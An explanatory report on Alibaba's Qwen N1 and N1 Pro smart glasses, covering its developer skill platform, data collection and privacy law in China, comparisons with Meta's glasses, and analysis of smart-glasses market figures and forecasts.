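### Skills and the open platform

Other companies and developers can add functions, called skills, to the Qwen assistant. Alibaba opened the Qwen platform to them on 10 August 2026 for phones, computers and glasses, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Opens Qwen Platform to Outside Developers* (2026). The first partners came from more than ten sectors and included the courier SF Express, the home-rental company Ziroom and the appliance maker Midea, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 11)* (2026).

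According to IT之家's *千问开放AI眼镜生态，支持自建导游、教练、巡检等多种skill* (2026), a developer makes a skill for the glasses by describing in ordinary language what it should do and giving it access to functions such as the camera and voice. A cooking skill, for example, could watch the pan and guide the wearer through a recipe. Companies can also order a more specialised version, such as one that helps staff inspect shop shelves or machines against the company's own checklist.

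Another example is a skill that would warn people with impaired sight about steps and obstacles. It needs much more care than a recipe skill because a warning could arrive too late. If sending a picture to the servers and getting back a spoken warning takes three seconds, someone walking at 1.2 metres a second will have covered 3.6 metres and may already have reached the step. The skill could describe a room to someone standing still, but it could not replace a cane.

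Alibaba has started to open a "skill plaza" with six categories: entertainment, everyday services, office work, travel, sport and health, and learning. 智东西 reports that wearers add a skill and then call it by voice, without installing another app. More skills may not lead to more use, however. Li Hongwei, chief executive of the rival glasses maker RayNeo, said that AI glasses gained more than 200 functions in 2025 but that long-term use was below 6%, according to 雷峰网.

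Many skills need data from outside Alibaba. A program usually gets such data through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that another program accepts. A car park's API might take a number plate and return the fee. With an ordinary API, a programmer has to write code to connect each service to the assistant.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for describing these services to an AI model. The car park would run a small server that lists its functions, such as looking up a fee, and the information each one needs. When a driver asks what they owe, the model reads the list, picks the right function and fills in the number plate. Alibaba Cloud's *MCP* (2026) explains that developers who use Qwen models directly can connect up to ten servers, supplying an address, a description of the server's purpose and an access key for each.

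Alibaba announced MCP support for the Quark glasses in November 2025. The Qwen open platform also accepts companies' existing agents through standard protocols and provides accounts, payments and order handling, according to Internet Info Agency's *Qwen Open Platform Launches with Multi-Device Access and AI Agent Services* (2026). These connections let the assistant reach more services, but they don't equip it to handle problems such as a car park's server being down or a fee that looks wrong.

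### Whether developers can build for the glasses

Developers have had a way to build for the glasses since August, two months before the N1 launch, according to Caixin, IT之家 and Internet Info Agency. Skarredghost's statement on the blog The Ghost Howls that developers cannot build for them is therefore wrong if taken literally.

The statement makes more sense if it refers to the kind of development common on virtual-reality headsets, where a programmer can write an app that runs on the device and reads its sensors directly. A Qwen skill works through the assistant and can use only the functions that Alibaba has opened. In August, IT之家 listed photography and voice as available, with 3D display and body sensing to follow, but did not mention eye tracking. A developer could therefore make a museum guide that takes a picture when asked, but there is no published way to make one that follows the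 Pro wearer's gaze.

Alipay's payment software shows how a partner can get deeper access. Its guide requires an Android app on the glasses themselves, and the manufacturer must give that app permission to use the camera and other parts. Companies that work closely with Alibaba may be able to do the same on the N1, but this route is not generally open to independent developers. Developers outside China have even fewer options, since Alibaba sells the N1 only in China and even Qoder's version for the glasses accepts only Chinese accounts.

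## What the glasses record and who agrees to it

Both models can collect speech, pictures of the wearer's surroundings and details of purchases. The N1 Pro can also collect gaze, iris patterns and body readings. Some of the data concerns other people, such as a colleague in a meeting or someone in the wearer's phone book, who may not know the glasses are there.

### Where the data goes

Alibaba publishes separate terms for some functions of its glasses. Together with the launch reports, they give a partial account of where the data goes:

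| Data | Where processing happens | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images for scene sensing | On the glasses | No recipient named |
| Photographs and video | On the glasses and the phone, sometimes on Alibaba's servers | The wearer, and Alibaba when its servers refine a picture or answer a question about it |
| Speech to the assistant | Mostly on Alibaba's servers | Alibaba |
| Phone contacts, for voice calls | On Alibaba's servers | Alibaba |
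| Location, for directions | On the phone and through Amap | Amap |
| Gaze | Unclear | Presumably Alibaba, at least for the item the wearer asks about |
| Iris | Unclear, though the Qualcomm chip protects the data | Presumably Alipay, at least for the result of the check |
| Pulse, blood oxygen, skin temperature | On the glasses, then by Qwen's health model | Alibaba |
| Purchases | Through Alipay | Alipay and the shop |

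The entry for body readings is based partly on 송's report that the Pro's health sensors send their measurements to Qwen. Purchases can reveal more than the amount paid. For example, the parking requests in Alipay's guide for glasses makers include the car's number plate.

Alibaba's terms are most detailed on voice calls. They allow the company to copy the names and numbers in the wearer's phone book each time the wearer enables the call function. Alibaba keeps an encrypted backup on its servers. A wearer who enables the function to call one friend may therefore give Alibaba the number of everyone in their phone book, without those people's consent. The wearer can switch the function off and delete the contacts in the phone app.

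For navigation, Alibaba's terms refer the wearer to the agreement of a second company, Amap. A wearer who wants to know how long Amap keeps a route has to look there.

Neither set of terms gives a retention period, and the launch reports do not give one for gaze, iris or body data. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to tell people how long they will keep personal data, so a general privacy policy may include this information.

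It is also unclear whether Alibaba uses recordings from the glasses to train its models. *千问发布三款AI穿戴个人智能体硬件* (2026), a report in the newspaper 证券日报 (Securities Daily), gives an industry view that such devices collect context and personal data for the assistant, and that this data then helps improve the model. That would give Alibaba a commercial reason to train on the recordings, but it has not confirmed that it does so for the N1.

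### Automatic pictures

Always-on scene sensing is optional, but according to 송, eWeek analysed Alibaba's terms and found that automatic photo capture is on by default once the wearer enables sensing. A traveller who turned on sensing to hear the gate number for a train could therefore also start taking photographs without choosing to.

The pictures appear to be for the comic-style album of everyday moments, called AI灵感画集 (roughly "AI inspiration album"). RFID世界网 compares it to the comic diary from Looki, which sells a wearable camera. Alibaba has not explained the process in detail, but presumably the sensing chip picks out a moment and wakes the main camera, and software later selects from the day's pictures.

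智东西 reported that the wearer has to turn the album on, which seems to contradict eWeek. Both accounts could be right if the switch for scene sensing also controls the pictures, or if the album has its own switch but the camera collects material for it by default. 송's account of the terms is second-hand, but terms of use are usually better evidence of a default setting than a launch presentation. A separate switch for automatic pictures, off until the wearer turns it on, would remove the doubt.

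Alibaba's assurances do not rule out the glasses taking pictures automatically. Sensing can be separate from recording and still trigger it. 雁秋 also reports that proactive services need the user's authorisation and that the user confirms key actions. The examples given are sending and paying, so taking a picture may not need confirmation.

Automatic capture also removes a warning for bystanders. People nearby may notice an ordinary photograph because the wearer touches the frame or speaks a command. If the glasses took a picture every ten minutes, they would take 54 in nine hours without either signal. The recording light might be the only sign that a picture was being taken.

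### A meeting that the glasses transcribe

If five people meet in an office and one of them is wearing an N1 with automatic meeting notes set up, the glasses recognise the room, detect conversation and start to record.

The wearer agreed to this by turning on scene sensing and the note-taking task, but the other four people have not agreed. They will know about the recording only if the wearer tells them, because a spoken notice would play through speakers next to the wearer's ears. The launch reports do not mention an announcement for the rest of the room, whereas video-call software usually shows everyone a notice when a recording starts.

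A light on the frame might not help colleagues much. The launch reports do not describe the N1's recording light or when it comes on. On camera glasses, the light normally shows that the camera is in use, but meeting notes need only the microphones, so it may stay off. If it does come on, colleagues may think the wearer is filming. They still would not know that their words were being transcribed, or that a copy might be on Alibaba's servers.

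Only the wearer can control the glasses. A colleague who notices them after ten minutes can ask the wearer to stop, but the glasses have already recorded those ten minutes, and the colleague has to trust the wearer to delete the recording. If the wearer is the boss, a junior employee may not feel able to ask.

Alibaba's promise about key actions helps at the end of the meeting, when the wearer decides whether to send the notes to anyone, but not at the start, when recording begins. A reminder to record, instead of an automatic start, would give the wearer time to ask the other people in the room first.

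### Why a recording light is a weak safeguard

A recording light can protect bystanders only if they notice it, know what it means and can rely on it to work. *当智能眼镜成“行走的摄像头”，隐私边界如何守住？* (2026), a report in 工人日报 (Workers' Daily), quotes Zhao Zihao, who had bought a pair of smart glasses a month earlier. He had used them to record conversations in public and thought the light made this clear to people nearby, but one of his roommates still had to ask whether the glasses were recording.

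The same report found shops selling stickers that cover the light without blocking the camera. They cost a few yuan, and one had sold 6,000. Its seller advertised filming with no light and no alarm, which suggests that some glasses can detect a covered light and that the sticker gets around the check. In November, 华龙网's *不到10元，AI眼镜秒变“偷拍神器”！一张遮光贴就能撕开隐私红线？* (2026) also covered the stickers and gave a price of under 10 yuan. None of these reports describes a test on an N1, so it is unclear whether a sticker would work on one.

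In June 2026 a passenger reportedly used AI glasses to film flight attendants during boarding and then published the footage. The case drew national attention to the problem. Wu's *AI glasses reportedly used to film flight attendants without consent* (2026) reported that Rokid responded with an action plan. According to the OECD's *AI Smart Glasses Used for Covert Recording Spark Privacy Scandal in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, Rokid removed the offending content and upgraded its privacy safeguards.

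A phone held up at eye level is easy to recognise, but someone filming with smart glasses may appear to be looking across the room. Defenders of the glasses often point out that anyone can already film strangers with a phone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, replies that makers design the glasses to look like normal ones, and that reviewers' own friends often fail to notice the cameras. The N1 also looks like normal glasses, which benefits its wearer but means other people may not notice its camera.

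The usual methods of asking for consent also work poorly for glasses. Hurley (2025) reports a privacy expert's view in *AR glasses blur the lines* that glasses make it less obvious when a company is collecting data. A website can show visitors a notice and wait for an answer. Glasses can do that for the wearer, through the phone, but not for a stranger they might record on a train.

### Why gaze data is sensitive

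The Pro does not have to keep a picture of the eye to keep a revealing record of what the wearer looked at. The record could be just two numbers for each reading, giving the position of the gaze in the scene. At 30 readings a second and 4 bytes each, eight hours would take up:

30 × 3,600 × 8 × 4 = 3,456,000 bytes

That is about 3.5 megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph. A company could store years of such data cheaply, though Alibaba has not said it stores any.

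The gaze positions mean little on their own, but the Pro's software matches them to objects and words. The record could show that someone spent nine seconds looking at a packet of sleeping pills, checked the price and walked on. Neither a purchase history nor a search history would include this. Knowing what people considered but did not buy could be valuable to a company that sells goods online. There is no evidence that Alibaba uses gaze data for advertising.

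Skarredghost likes the idea of eye tracking on glasses but worries mainly that people have little control over where they look. Their eyes go to whatever interests them, and nobody can fake that all day. Someone can decide not to type an embarrassing question, but they may glance at an attractive stranger before deciding whether to look.

雁秋 adds that the length of a look and changes in the pupil are themselves biometric information. Pupils react mostly to light, but they also widen with mental effort and excitement. If the pulse and gaze records can be matched by time, they could show what the wearer was looking at just before their heart sped up. Alibaba already planned to combine such data to detect eye strain, and LeiTech heard at the July preview that the advice would become more personal as long-term data built up.

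Gaze tracking can affect other people too. 雁秋 gives the example of a meeting in which the AI works out which colleague or document the wearer is looking at. Colleagues may find that uncomfortable even if the glasses save nothing.

Skarredghost thinks people in China pay less attention to privacy, and so expects Alibaba to have little trouble over this. The anger over the flight attendants suggests otherwise, at least for covert filming.

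### What Chinese law requires

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has stricter rules for sensitive personal information, which includes biometric data, health data, financial accounts and records of a person's movements. Most of what the Pro's extra sensors collect therefore falls into this category. A company may process such data only for a specific purpose and when sufficiently necessary. If it relies on consent, it needs separate consent, which means the person agrees to that particular use and not just to a general contract.

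Lu Yutong, a law lecturer at Renmin University of China, told Workers' Daily (工人日报) that voiceprints and gaze tracks count as sensitive. On this reading, a Pro owner should be able to accept the iris check for payments but refuse to let Alibaba keep a gaze record. Lu criticized makers for generally using one blanket agreement, which doesn't let users decide on each kind of data separately.

Alibaba's terms for voice calls are better than that in one respect, because they cover a single function. But a user who ticks one box accepts all of them, including the use of voice data, the upload of the phone book and the phone permissions. Using the function also counts as agreement under the terms. Gaze and iris data would need more specific consent. The launch reports do not show the consent screens for either.

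The law protects bystanders less from the wearer than from Alibaba. It does not apply to individuals who handle personal information for personal or family affairs, so it normally does not cover a holiday photograph with a stranger in it. That exemption does not extend to what Alibaba does with the data on its servers. The transcribed meeting is harder to classify, since work is not a family matter and the employer may also be responsible. If the software identified each speaker by voice, it would be processing the voiceprints of four people who had not seen Alibaba's terms.

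The Civil Code covers some cases the privacy law leaves out. Lu said that secretly filming a person's likeness or private activities with smart glasses violates their rights even in a public place. This is hard to prove because victims may not find out until the video is circulating, and by then other people may have downloaded or edited it.

Makers can also be liable. A company that leaks personal information must compensate those harmed unless it can prove it was not at fault. Lu also thinks the lack of a tamper-proof recording light could be a product defect, which would make the maker responsible for resulting harm. That gives companies a reason to counter the stickers. Other experts quoted by 工人日报 want shopping sites to screen out such products. Alibaba both makes glasses and runs two of China's largest shopping sites, although the newspaper does not name the sites that sold the stickers.

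Rules written specifically for smart glasses are still voluntary. In June 2026, ten companies signed a self-discipline convention on trustworthy AI glasses, drafted under the guidance of a bureau of China's industry ministry. It asks companies to keep data secure, respect users' privacy and be open about their algorithms. *China keeps an eye on AI smart glasses* (Jiang, 2026) describes a voluntary code introduced that month as the industry's first and links it to public anger over covert filming. 工人日报 names RayNeo, Huawei and ZTE among the ten signatories. It is unclear whether Alibaba signed.

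In August, Lu was still calling for detailed standards on what glasses may collect, how they show that they are recording and how they encrypt sensitive data. Without such standards, buyers have to rely on each maker's choices.

### The disputes over Meta's glasses

According to the EFF's summary, an investigation by Swedish newspapers found that workers were reviewing and labelling footage from Meta's glasses that included nudity, sex and people using the toilet. Meta told the BBC that its terms of use allowed this as part of AI training. The wearer had accepted those terms, but a partner or guest who appeared in the footage had not.

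The EFF advises buyers that photos and videos taken with the camera button on Meta's glasses stay on the glasses until they move to the phone, but that Meta's app imports them automatically unless the user changes the setting. Meta AI also saves recordings of users' conversations with it by default, and users who object have to delete them by hand.

According to Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses*, the company can use machine learning and trained human reviewers to process stored voice interactions. A reviewer might check, for example, whether the glasses took a photograph when the user asked for one. The Indian version of Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) defines voice interactions to include accidental activations and background sound. A bystander's words can therefore end up in the log even when the wearer did not mean to record anything.

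Meta automatically uses what it calls "Essential Data" to keep the glasses working and secure. Users can also allow it to use "Additional Data" to improve and personalise products. Meta's disclosure for its AI app sets no fixed retention period for data about the performance and use of the glasses. The company keeps this data for as long as it needs to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests.

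Meta's documents discuss human review, but Alibaba's terms for calls and navigation do not mention it. This omission doesn't rule out that people at Alibaba listen to recordings or look at pictures. Wearers who use the N1 for meeting notes or automatic pictures, and the people around them, have good reason to ask whether this happens.

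## How the glasses compare with Meta's, and the state of the market

Bloomberg calls Meta the leader of the smart-glasses industry. Meta makes its glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group behind Ray-Ban and Oakley. Press reports often compare the N1 with a Meta pair, but Meta's starting prices range from $249 to $799, so how the N1 compares depends heavily on which pair they choose.

### Meta's range at the end of 2026

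| Glasses | Announced | Starting price | Camera | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | September 2025 | $799 | Yes | Yes |
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) | September 2025 | $379 | Yes | No |
| Meta Glasses | June 2026 | $299 | Yes | No |
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | September 2026 | $449 | Yes | No |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | September 2026 | $349 | No | No |
| Meta Adventurer, new version | September 2026 | $249 | Yes | No |

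These are launch prices. The Display has a screen in the lens for messages, directions and translated subtitles. It comes with the Neural Band, a wristband that detects electrical signals from the muscles so the wearer can control the glasses with small hand movements (Meta, 2025).

In June, Meta added a line under its own name, with three frame styles and an assistant that runs on Muse Spark, a model Meta built for its own products (Meta, 2026). It added more glasses in September at Connect, its yearly conference. *Meta Debuts New Ray-Ban AI Glasses With Canadian Pricing* (Quintet, 2026) describes the Gen 3 as slimmer than the Gen 2, with an hour more battery life and a button that can start the assistant. The Gen 3 costs $70 more than the Gen 2 did at launch, and both offer 3K video.

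Meta's Audio model has no camera, the part behind most of the company's privacy disputes. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag* that it weighs 43 grams and was due to go on sale on 13 October, the day Alibaba launched the N1. Meta also announced a $1,300 pair for 2027, which is a different kind of product from the N1. Horaczek (2026), in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*, describes it as a virtual-reality headset in a much smaller form. Its processor and battery are in a separate unit that clips to the pocket.

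### The closest match for the N1

In 吕's comparison, Meta's $799 Display costs more than twice as much as the N1, but much of that price is for a screen and a wristband that the N1 does not have. Alibaba's counterpart to the Display is the Qwen S1. 吕 also converts $799 to 5,684 yuan, an implied rate of 7.11 yuan to the dollar. At the rate of about 6.66 that Bloomberg used in October, the Display costs about 5,320 yuan.

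The nearest Meta model is the Gen 3, which also has a camera and no display. The specifications below come from the two companies, except the N1's weight, which comes from press reports. The Gen 3's specifications are from Meta's *Compare AI glasses*, and its weight range is the one Gangwar gives for Meta's camera models.

| | N1 | N1 Pro | Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | 2,899 yuan (about $435) | 3,399 yuan (about $510) | $449 |
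| Price at launch after discount and subsidy | 2,218 yuan (about $333) | 2,600 yuan (about $390) | – |
| Weight | About 40 g | 40–44 g | 51.5–53.8 g |
| Camera | 50 megapixels | 50 megapixels | 12 megapixels |
| Video | 4K at 30 frames a second | Same | 3K at 30 frames a second |
| Running time | 9 hours | 8 hours | Up to 9 hours |
| Extra power | Swappable battery, 700 mAh case | Same | 50 hours from the charging case |
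| Display | None | None | None |
| Eye tracking | No | Yes | None listed |
| Body sensors | No | Pulse, blood oxygen, skin temperature | None listed |
| Payment in shops | Alipay | Alipay, with iris check | None listed |
| Assistant | Qwen | Qwen | Meta AI |
| Countries of sale | China | China | Not China; mainly North America, Europe and Australia |

Bloomberg concluded from its starting price of 2,999 yuan that the N1 was no cheaper than Meta's Ray-Ban glasses and that Alibaba was competing on quality and features. The list prices support this, but they treat tax differently. Chinese shop prices include value-added tax, normally 13%, while American list prices leave out sales tax. After the 10% launch discount, and before the subsidy that the government pays, the N1 brings in:

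2,899 × 0.90 ÷ 1.13 = 2,309 yuan, or about $346

That is the amount left for the shop and Alibaba together, and it is 23% less than the Gen 3's $449. Alibaba was therefore competing on price too, at least during the launch offer. A buyer who only wants a camera and an assistant can pay even less for Meta's new Adventurer, which starts at $249.

Meta's glasses are better for a week away from a socket because their charging case adds 50 hours of use. The N1's 700 mAh case adds less than 12 hours, if the glasses' two temple batteries hold 544 mAh together and last nine hours. But the N1 is better for someone who needs prescription lenses all day, because it keeps working during a battery change, whereas the wearer has to take Meta's glasses off to charge them in the case.

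The Pro's sensors are the clearest difference. Meta put eye cameras and a pulse sensor into its Aria research glasses, so it knows how to build them. It probably left them out of the Gen 3 because of cost, weight and battery life, and could add them to a later model. The standard N1 has fewer advantages over the Gen 3: a lighter frame, more pixels, a swappable battery, scene sensing and access to Alipay.

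The two companies' assistants are harder to compare. In June, Meta offered the Muse Spark version of its assistant on its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses only in the United States and Canada, so wearers elsewhere may have had an older version. Meta listed 20 languages for live translation on its own-brand glasses, including Chinese, Japanese and Arabic.

Meta also has a personal agent, called Muse. *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse can plan travel, book reservations and order groceries, with partners such as OpenTable and Spotify. Meta said in September that Muse was coming to its glasses. On 12 October, the day before the N1 launch, it released new models meant to improve Muse's long-term memory and its ability to carry out tasks, according to 虎嗅网. Qwen and Muse are therefore designed for much the same errands. Buyers would learn more from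 a comparison of how often each one completes a booking correctly than from the camera specifications.

### Different countries, different buyers

For now the two companies' glasses hardly compete for the same customers. Alibaba sells the N1 only in China. Meta lists 17 countries for its own-brand glasses: the United States, Canada, Australia and 14 in Europe. China is not among them, or among the four countries that Quintet names for Meta's next expansion (Singapore, South Korea, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates).

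Ray-Ban Meta glasses bought abroad are much less useful in China, which blocks Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The N1 would still take photographs outside China, but many of its functions rely on food delivery and shopping services built for life there. Buyers in China are more likely to compare the N1 with Xiaomi or Huawei glasses than with Meta's.

Alibaba would compete directly with Meta if it released the international version it promised in March. Singapore would be a natural place to start, because many people there speak Chinese and Chinese visitors already use Alipay in its shops. Meta's glasses would probably be on sale there first, with a wide choice of frames and with opticians who can fit prescription lenses. Meta plans to offer more than 100 combinations of frame, colour and lens by the end of 2026.

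### Chinese rivals and Google

吕 and 虎嗅网 give launch prices for several Chinese competitors. The last column shows the price of each pair after the subsidy, assuming that all of them qualify and still sell at their original price. It excludes the N1's temporary discount.

| Glasses | Launch | Starting price | After subsidy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi AI glasses | June 2025 | 1,999 yuan | 1,699 yuan |
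| Li Auto Livis | December 2025 | 1,999 yuan | 1,699 yuan |
| Huawei AI glasses | April 2026 | 2,499 yuan | 2,124 yuan |
| Qwen N1 | October 2026 | 2,899 yuan | 2,464 yuan |
| Rokid Glasses | September 2025 | 3,299 yuan | 2,804 yuan |
| Qwen N1 Pro | October 2026 | 3,399 yuan | 2,899 yuan |

On this basis the N1 costs 340 yuan more than Huawei's pair and 765 yuan more than Xiaomi's. The launch discount cuts the gap with Huawei to 94 yuan.

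Huawei is probably the most direct rival. Its glasses can take pictures, recognise objects and pay through Alipay, so an Alibaba customer does not need Alibaba's glasses to pay in a shop. The Livis glasses from Li Auto, a carmaker, control the air conditioning and windows of the owner's car. Alibaba cannot easily copy this feature, which gives Li Auto drivers a good reason to buy the glasses but is of no use to anyone else.

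Rokid sells glasses with a display for slightly less than the Pro. A traveller who wants to read translated subtitles would be better off with the Rokid pair, while the Pro suits someone more interested in body readings or in asking about what they are looking at. RayNeo sells both types. Its V4 is for photography, while its iO has a display for each eye, and RayNeo also promises proactive AI on the iO. 虎嗅网 observes that so many brands now offer photography, translation, object recognition and reminders that it is hard for any of them to stand out.

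Cheaper display glasses could put more pressure on the N1. An industry veteran quoted in *中国智能眼镜市场分化，音频类下跌、AR类上涨，上游影响几何？* (2026), by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), expected glasses with a single-colour green display to reach the market in volume in the fourth quarter of 2026, at shop prices of 1,500 to 1,800 yuan. If this one person's estimate is right, buyers will be able to get glasses with a simple display for less than the price of the N1, which has no display.

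Google showed glasses running its Gemini assistant in May 2026. In the demonstration, Gemini prepared a coffee order in the delivery app DoorDash and left the user to confirm it, much as Alibaba requires confirmation for payments. Google can build on its Android operating system, search and maps, but its main services are not available in mainland China, so its glasses are a much bigger threat to Meta than to the N1.

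### Did China's market shrink?

Alibaba launched the N1 just after the first reported fall in China's smart-glasses market. The research firm IDC counted 611,000 units shipped in China in the second quarter of 2026, 8.0% fewer than a year earlier. Worldwide shipments rose 35.3% to 3.547 million, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026).

IDC's category of "smart eyewear" is broad. It includes glasses that only play sound and even virtual-reality (VR) and mixed-reality (MR) headsets. 金融界's *IDC报告：2026年第二季度全球智能眼镜增长35.3%* (2026) gives enough of IDC's totals, shares and growth rates to calculate the number of each type in China:

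| Type | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio glasses without a camera | 413,000 | 148,000 | −64% |
| Camera glasses, such as the N1 | 101,000 | 184,000 | +81% |
| Glasses with a display | 115,000 | 256,000 | +123% |
| VR and MR headsets | 36,000 | 23,000 | −34% |
| All types | 664,000 | 611,000 | −8% |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.)

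Audio-only glasses account for the whole decline. Their shipments fell by about 264,000, five times the fall in total shipments. Excluding audio-only glasses and headsets, shipments roughly doubled, from 216,000 units to about 440,000, so IDC's headline figure is a poor guide to demand for glasses like the N1.

Yang Lei, marketing director of the contract manufacturer 魔力宝科技, described the same change to 第一财经. Yang said the company made up to 5,000 pairs of audio glasses a day at the peak, between late 2024 and mid-2025, and has since moved nearly half of its capacity to camera glasses. Chen Jun, chief analyst at the research firm Sigmaintell, said more capable products were replacing audio glasses. Another manufacturer pointed out that audio glasses are also easy to make, since any company that can build earphones can build them.

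雁秋 explains the cooling market differently, arguing that smart glasses have run out of buyers attracted by novelty and that people do not buy a second pair for photography and translation, which phones also offer. That may have been true of audio glasses in the second quarter, but it does not fit the 81% rise in shipments of camera glasses. Growth was slowing, though, as camera glasses shipments had risen 513% in the first quarter, from a very low base. Xiaomi did not launch its pair until June 2025, so growth in later quarters is measured against a higher base.

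Ye Qingqing, IDC's analyst for China, said buyers remained cautious despite the subsidy and promotions. 陈 said no pair of AI glasses had yet become a mass-market hit.

Outside China, where Meta sells its products, the number of display-free glasses (audio and camera models combined) rose 96% from a year earlier to about 2.16 million in the second quarter. These figures come from subtracting the Chinese figures from IDC's worldwide ones. In China, the same category shrank by a third. Chinese buyers have more moderately priced display glasses to choose from, which may explain part of the difference.

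### Why the research firms' figures differ

Reports on the N1 also quote much faster growth. 雁秋 cites the research firms Omdia, which counted 4.2 million AI glasses worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 127%, and Counterpoint, which put growth for the same period at 263%. These figures do not contradict a fall of 8% in China, because they cover the whole world over six months. They should be compared with IDC's worldwide total for the half-year, which was 7.114 million units, up 70.5%, according to 每日经济新闻's *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026).

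Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each firm counts. IDC's total is 2.9 million units higher than Omdia's and includes headsets and audio glasses that may have no AI functions. Slow-growing products lower the overall growth rate. Without headsets, IDC's worldwide growth for the second quarter would be 57% instead of 35%.

Growth rates also depend heavily on the previous year's count in a young market, so the number of units is usually more useful. Omdia's figures imply about 1.85 million AI glasses in the first half of 2025. If Counterpoint had counted the same 4.2 million in 2026, its 263% growth rate would imply only 1.16 million a year earlier. A difference of about 700,000 pairs in the 2025 counts would be enough to raise the growth rate from 127% to 263%.

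### The forecast for 2026

吕 quotes IDC's forecast that China's smart glasses shipments would rise from about 2.75 million in 2025 to 4.915 million in 2026, and that global shipments would reach 23.687 million in 2026. IDC probably made the forecast before the first-half results were known.

China shipped 610,000 units in the first quarter, up 23.5%, according to DoNews' *2026年Q1全球智能眼镜出货增130.1%，中国位列第三*, a machine-written news brief whose worldwide figure fits IDC's half-year total. The forecast then requires:

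4,915,000 − 610,000 − 611,000 = 3,694,000 units in the second half

That is about 1.85 million a quarter, three times the rate in the first half. Some increase is normal, because China's biggest shopping festival, Singles' Day, falls on 11 November. For comparison, IDC's growth rates imply 1.16 million units in the first half of 2025, which leaves 1.59 million, or 58% of the annual total, for the second half.

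If 2026 followed the same pattern, China would ship about 2.9 million units, 5% more than in 2025 and 41% below the forecast of 4.915 million. To reach the forecast, second-half shipments would have to be 2.3 times those of a year earlier, after growing only 5% in the first half. That is very unlikely unless cheap display glasses sell extremely well.

The worldwide forecast also looks too high. The total for the first half was 7.114 million units, so meeting the forecast would take 16.573 million in the second half, more than twice as many. Meta's new models and the Christmas season will help, but the second half would have to average 8.3 million units a quarter, compared with 3.5 million in the second quarter.

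### The third quarter and the N1's first sales

观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026) reports that 240,000 consumer AI and AR devices were sold in China in the third quarter, up 10% from a year earlier and 4% from the previous quarter, according to the Chinese research firm CINNO. Annual growth was much slower than the 108% CINNO had measured in the first quarter.

CINNO's figures cannot be read as a continuation of IDC's. CINNO's growth rate implies about 231,000 devices in the second quarter, when IDC counted 611,000. CINNO excludes audio-only glasses and VR headsets, which accounts for about 170,000 of the difference. Part of the remaining 210,000 may be the difference between shipments, which include unsold stock in shops, and sales to customers. CINNO may also cover fewer shops or classify products differently.

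If IDC's count also rose by 4%, to about 635,000, meeting the forecast would take more than 3 million units in the fourth quarter, five times as many as in the second.

CINNO's breakdown is less encouraging for the N1 than IDC's:

| Type, third quarter of 2026 | Share of sales | Approximate units |
|---|---|---|
| AR headsets | 44% | 106,000 |
| Self-contained AR glasses with a display | 34% | 82,000 |
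| Display-free AI glasses | 22% | 53,000 |

Sales of self-contained display glasses rose by 116%, or about 44,000 units. The whole market grew by only 22,000 units, so combined sales of the other two types must have fallen by about 22,000. CINNO attributes the slowdown mainly to display-free AI glasses, a category the N1 joined two weeks after the quarter ended. Some customers may have been waiting for new models, since Qwen previewed the N1 in September. But 雁秋's argument about the end of novelty buying fits these figures better than it fits IDC's for the spring.

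The category is also small. If Alibaba sold 20,000 N1 and N1 Pro glasses in three months, that would equal 38% of the display-free AI glasses CINNO counted in the third quarter. A high ranking on a shopping site could therefore represent modest sales.

Singles' Day totals need similar care, because a count of orders includes pairs that buyers later return, and online customers in China can generally return goods within seven days. IDC published its first two quarterly reports of 2026 about eleven weeks after each quarter ended. On that schedule, its fourth-quarter count, the first to include the N1, would appear around March 2027.

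## Why Alibaba makes glasses

Smart glasses are a tiny market for a company as large as Alibaba. Its revenue in the quarter before the N1 launch was 271.5 billion yuan, while smart-glasses shipments in all of China were about 600,000 units a quarter. Alibaba's reasons for making glasses have more to do with its AI assistant and the shopping, travel and payment services the assistant can use.

### What "full-stack" means

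When Alibaba (2026) announced its June-quarter results, chief executive Eddie Wu credited the company's "full-stack AI capabilities" for its growth. In computing, a stack is a set of layers, each relying on the one below, and a full-stack AI company owns most of them, from chips and data centres to the products people use.

When someone wearing an N1 asks the price of a pair of shoes, a Qwen model on Alibaba's servers can identify the shoes, Taobao can sell them and Alipay can take the payment. A rival that only makes glasses would have to pay someone else for the computing and the model, and would earn at most a commission on the sale.

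| Layer | What Alibaba has | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | T-Head, its chip-design business | Next AI chip due in early 2027 |
| Data centres and cloud | Alibaba Cloud | 61.0 billion yuan in quarterly revenue, up 53% |
| Models | Qwen | Newest large model has 2.4 trillion parameters |
| Assistant | Qwen app | More than 300 million monthly users in March 2026 |
| Services | Taobao, Tmall, food delivery, Amap, Fliggy | 197.2 billion yuan in quarterly e-commerce revenue, up 2% |
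| Devices | Glasses and earbuds | No sales figures published |

Alibaba says T-Head's AI chips are already in production at scale and supply computing power to its cloud business. *阿里2027财年第二季度财报* (杨, 2026) describes the next chip, the Zhenwu V900, and the latest large model, Qwen4-Max. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. The app user count comes from Deep News' *Alibaba Reports Q3 FY2026 Revenue of 284.84 Billion Yuan*, and Alibaba does not seem to have published a newer one.

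Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, makes AI chips that run in data centres, but the N1's three processors come from other companies. Alibaba also holds only a minority stake in Alipay's owner, so it does not collect all the profit from a payment.

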